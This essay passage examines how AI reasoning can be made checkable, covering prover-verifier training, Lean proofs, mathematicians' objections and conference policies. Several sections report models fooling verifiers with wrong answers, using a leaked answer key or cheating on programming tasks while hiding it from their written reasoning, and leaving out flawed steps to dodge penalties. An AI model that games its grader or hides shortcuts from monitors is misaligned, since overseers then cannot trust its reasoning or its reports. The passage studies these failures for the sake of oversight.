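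Dropping the two roles and rewarding provers only for the verifier's score didn't work either. Each prover eventually learned to get high scores with wrong answers. More rounds made the verifier harder to fool, but people became no better at judging the solutions.

Prover-verifier training can reward invalid reasoning, a gap that isn't visible in its results. The verifier learns to predict whether the *answer* is right. If a solution to Ana's problem reads "3 × 4 = 14, and 20 − 14 = 8", the training counts it as correct because 8 is the right answer, and pushes the verifier to accept it. The method therefore protects readers from convincing wrong answers, but not directly from right answers with bad reasoning.

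DeepSeekMath-V2 closes much of this gap without a sneaky prover. Its checker learned from mathematicians' scores for whole proofs, so the prover loses marks for a broken step even if the result is true.

Two methods from 2026 reward reasoning that another model can use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* cuts a reasoning trace short and has several "listener" models continue it to an answer. The model that wrote the trace gets a higher reward when the listeners can follow its reasoning. Yu and colleagues' reward for sufficiency works in a similar way. Both methods use a language model in place of a human reader. A capable model can easily fill in a missing step, so its success is weak evidence that a person could follow the same text.

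### Penalties that teach silence

A model that is penalised whenever its trace shows a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Suppose a model can look up the answer to Ana's problem in a leaked answer key. It earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.5 if its trace mentions the key.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the key and mentions it | 0.5 |
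| Works out the answer, succeeding 90% of the time | 0.9 |
| Uses the key and doesn't mention it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut is more rewarding than either.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

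A single accidental run is weak evidence, but a deliberate experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When this pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans. Google cites its own case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

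Process rewards carry some of the same risk. A model can avoid a penalty for a bad step by leaving it out, and graders miss omissions more often than any other flaw. A partial solution is to reward models for admitting flaws. DeepSeekMath-V2 does this by giving some credit for a failed proof if the model reports the failure. This works only if a checker can find the flaw independently, because otherwise the model has no incentive to report it.

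### A free trace and a separate explanation

Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model reason in whatever way gives the best answers and having a second model turn that reasoning into a proof that people can check. Only the proof would have to be readable. This might avoid the legibility tax, and it would not give the first model a reason to hide its intentions. Some products already separate reasoning from explanation. According to Bhambri and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write a trace, a summary and an answer, and the summary is meant for people.

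A separate explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1. Rewriting the reasoning can also remove evidence of a shortcut. In Young's tests with planted hints, final responses showed signs of the hint far less often than the reasoning traces did.

Whether an explanation needs to match how the model reached its answer depends on what the explanation is for. In mathematics, a valid explanation can settle the question regardless of what produced it. But suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and cites a shadow on the lung. The shadow may be real and the medical reasoning sound, yet the model may have relied on the make of the scanner, because the hospital with the sickest patients used that make. A doctor checking the explanation would find no error, and the model might still fail at another hospital.

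For such uses, developers would need to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, for instance by changing the cited evidence to see whether the diagnosis changes. They would also need to keep the original trace and avoid penalising its content, because such a trace is more likely to mention the scanner. While companies keep their traces private, only they can check whether a trace mentions it.

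### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, the separate explanation can be a formal proof, which gives the strongest available guarantee of validity. People or models write definitions, a statement and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and automated tools may help fill in routine steps. Lean then reduces the proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that its fixed rules of logic allow each one.

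Neither persuasive wording nor a right answer affects whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof. Lean would reject a circular argument or a fact that nobody supplied, both of which are flaws that Sun and colleagues planted in their solutions. If a step is missing, the proof fails unless an automated tool fills it in. Authors can deliberately leave a gap with a placeholder or an axiom of their own, but Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a proof depends on. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

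The reader still has to check the statement. Suppose Ana has only a 10-euro note and wants to buy notebooks for 12 euros. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean defines 10 − 12 as 0 for them, so it will accept a proof that her change is 0 euros, although she is 2 euros short. The proof is valid, but the formula doesn't express the question about change. A statement can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, if a theorem assumes that some number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number.

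Definitions matter even more in research. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To state the result formally, somebody has to define what it means for such a theory to exist. If the definition were too weak, a theory in which particles never interact might satisfy it, and a proof checker would still accept the proof. People who know the physics have to judge whether the formal definition captures the intended theory.

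In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on, which no proof checker tests for.

A checked proof can also leave people without an explanation. The kernel checks every step in the same way, so a proof that passes doesn't show which steps contain the idea and which are routine, or whether the method would work on another problem. An old example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a fully formal version in a proof checker called Coq.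 Nobody seriously doubts the theorem, but a long list of cases does little to explain why four colours are enough.

### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were pursuing famous problems. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field.

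The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. People nearly always needed new ideas to solve a famous problem, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore good evidence of new understanding. AI can now produce a solution without that understanding, so a solved problem has become something like a spurious feature, and a company that trains and advertises its models by counting solutions is rewarding that feature rather than understanding.

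Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any individual can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting an AI proof may take a community, and that this need not be a fault.

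The comparison is fair for length. But people wrote the classification, so each part once had someone who understood it and could answer questions about it. An AI proof may start with no such person. Mathematicians can still work out its ideas afterwards, as Nguyen expects, if they have the time and the inclination. The medallists worry that results are arriving too fast for this, often without a proper write-up.

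The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made authors' understanding a condition of acceptance. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, which covers the 2027 edition, describes how AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers feared talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, as well as a surge in submissions. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027.

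The new rules limit each author to five papers and require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for every paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one listed author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proofs, and how the work overcomes the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but not to deliver it. The video can't correct an error or supply a proof that the paper lacks. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

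So a paper with a valid proof can be rejected because its authors can't explain it. That rule makes more sense for a conference than for deciding which theorems are true, because a conference also exists to let researchers learn from one another. The video is an imperfect test, since it allows no questions and an author could rehearse a script that AI has written. STOC describes the rules as experiments, and it won't tell authors its decisions until February 2027.

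### Reliability or understanding

These disputes involve an older question about what entitles people to accept a result. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. They argue that researchers can trust the results if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable, such as tests against known cases and a history of success. On this view, people can trust a model with a good enough record even if it doesn't give reasons they understand.

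Fields medallist William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the opposing view for mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubt that the theorem was true. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

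A Lean proof leaves little room to dispute that a theorem is true. It offers more than a reliable track record because the kernel has checked this particular argument, and one can accept Thurston's view without doubting the result. Once experts have confirmed that the formal statement matches what they meant, they can accept the theorem before anyone understands the proof, but they still have to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues similarly hold that, for AI outputs in general, correctness is more important than understanding in high-stakes settings.

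Reliability is harder to establish without a checker, because a success rate is always measured over some class of cases, and somebody has to choose that class. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Von Osten could have called Hans a reliable calculator based on the horse's record, but nobody could tell which class of questions mattered until Pfungst understood what Hans was responding to.

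Doctors reasonably prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help, and a trial could support a diagnostic model in the same way. But the trial's results apply only to patients and equipment like those it included. If a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the make of the scanner, its record could look excellent until the hospital replaces the machine. A doctor who knew about the scanner would know when to stop trusting the record, but would get no warning from a clear, medically sound explanation that mentioned only the shadow on the lung.
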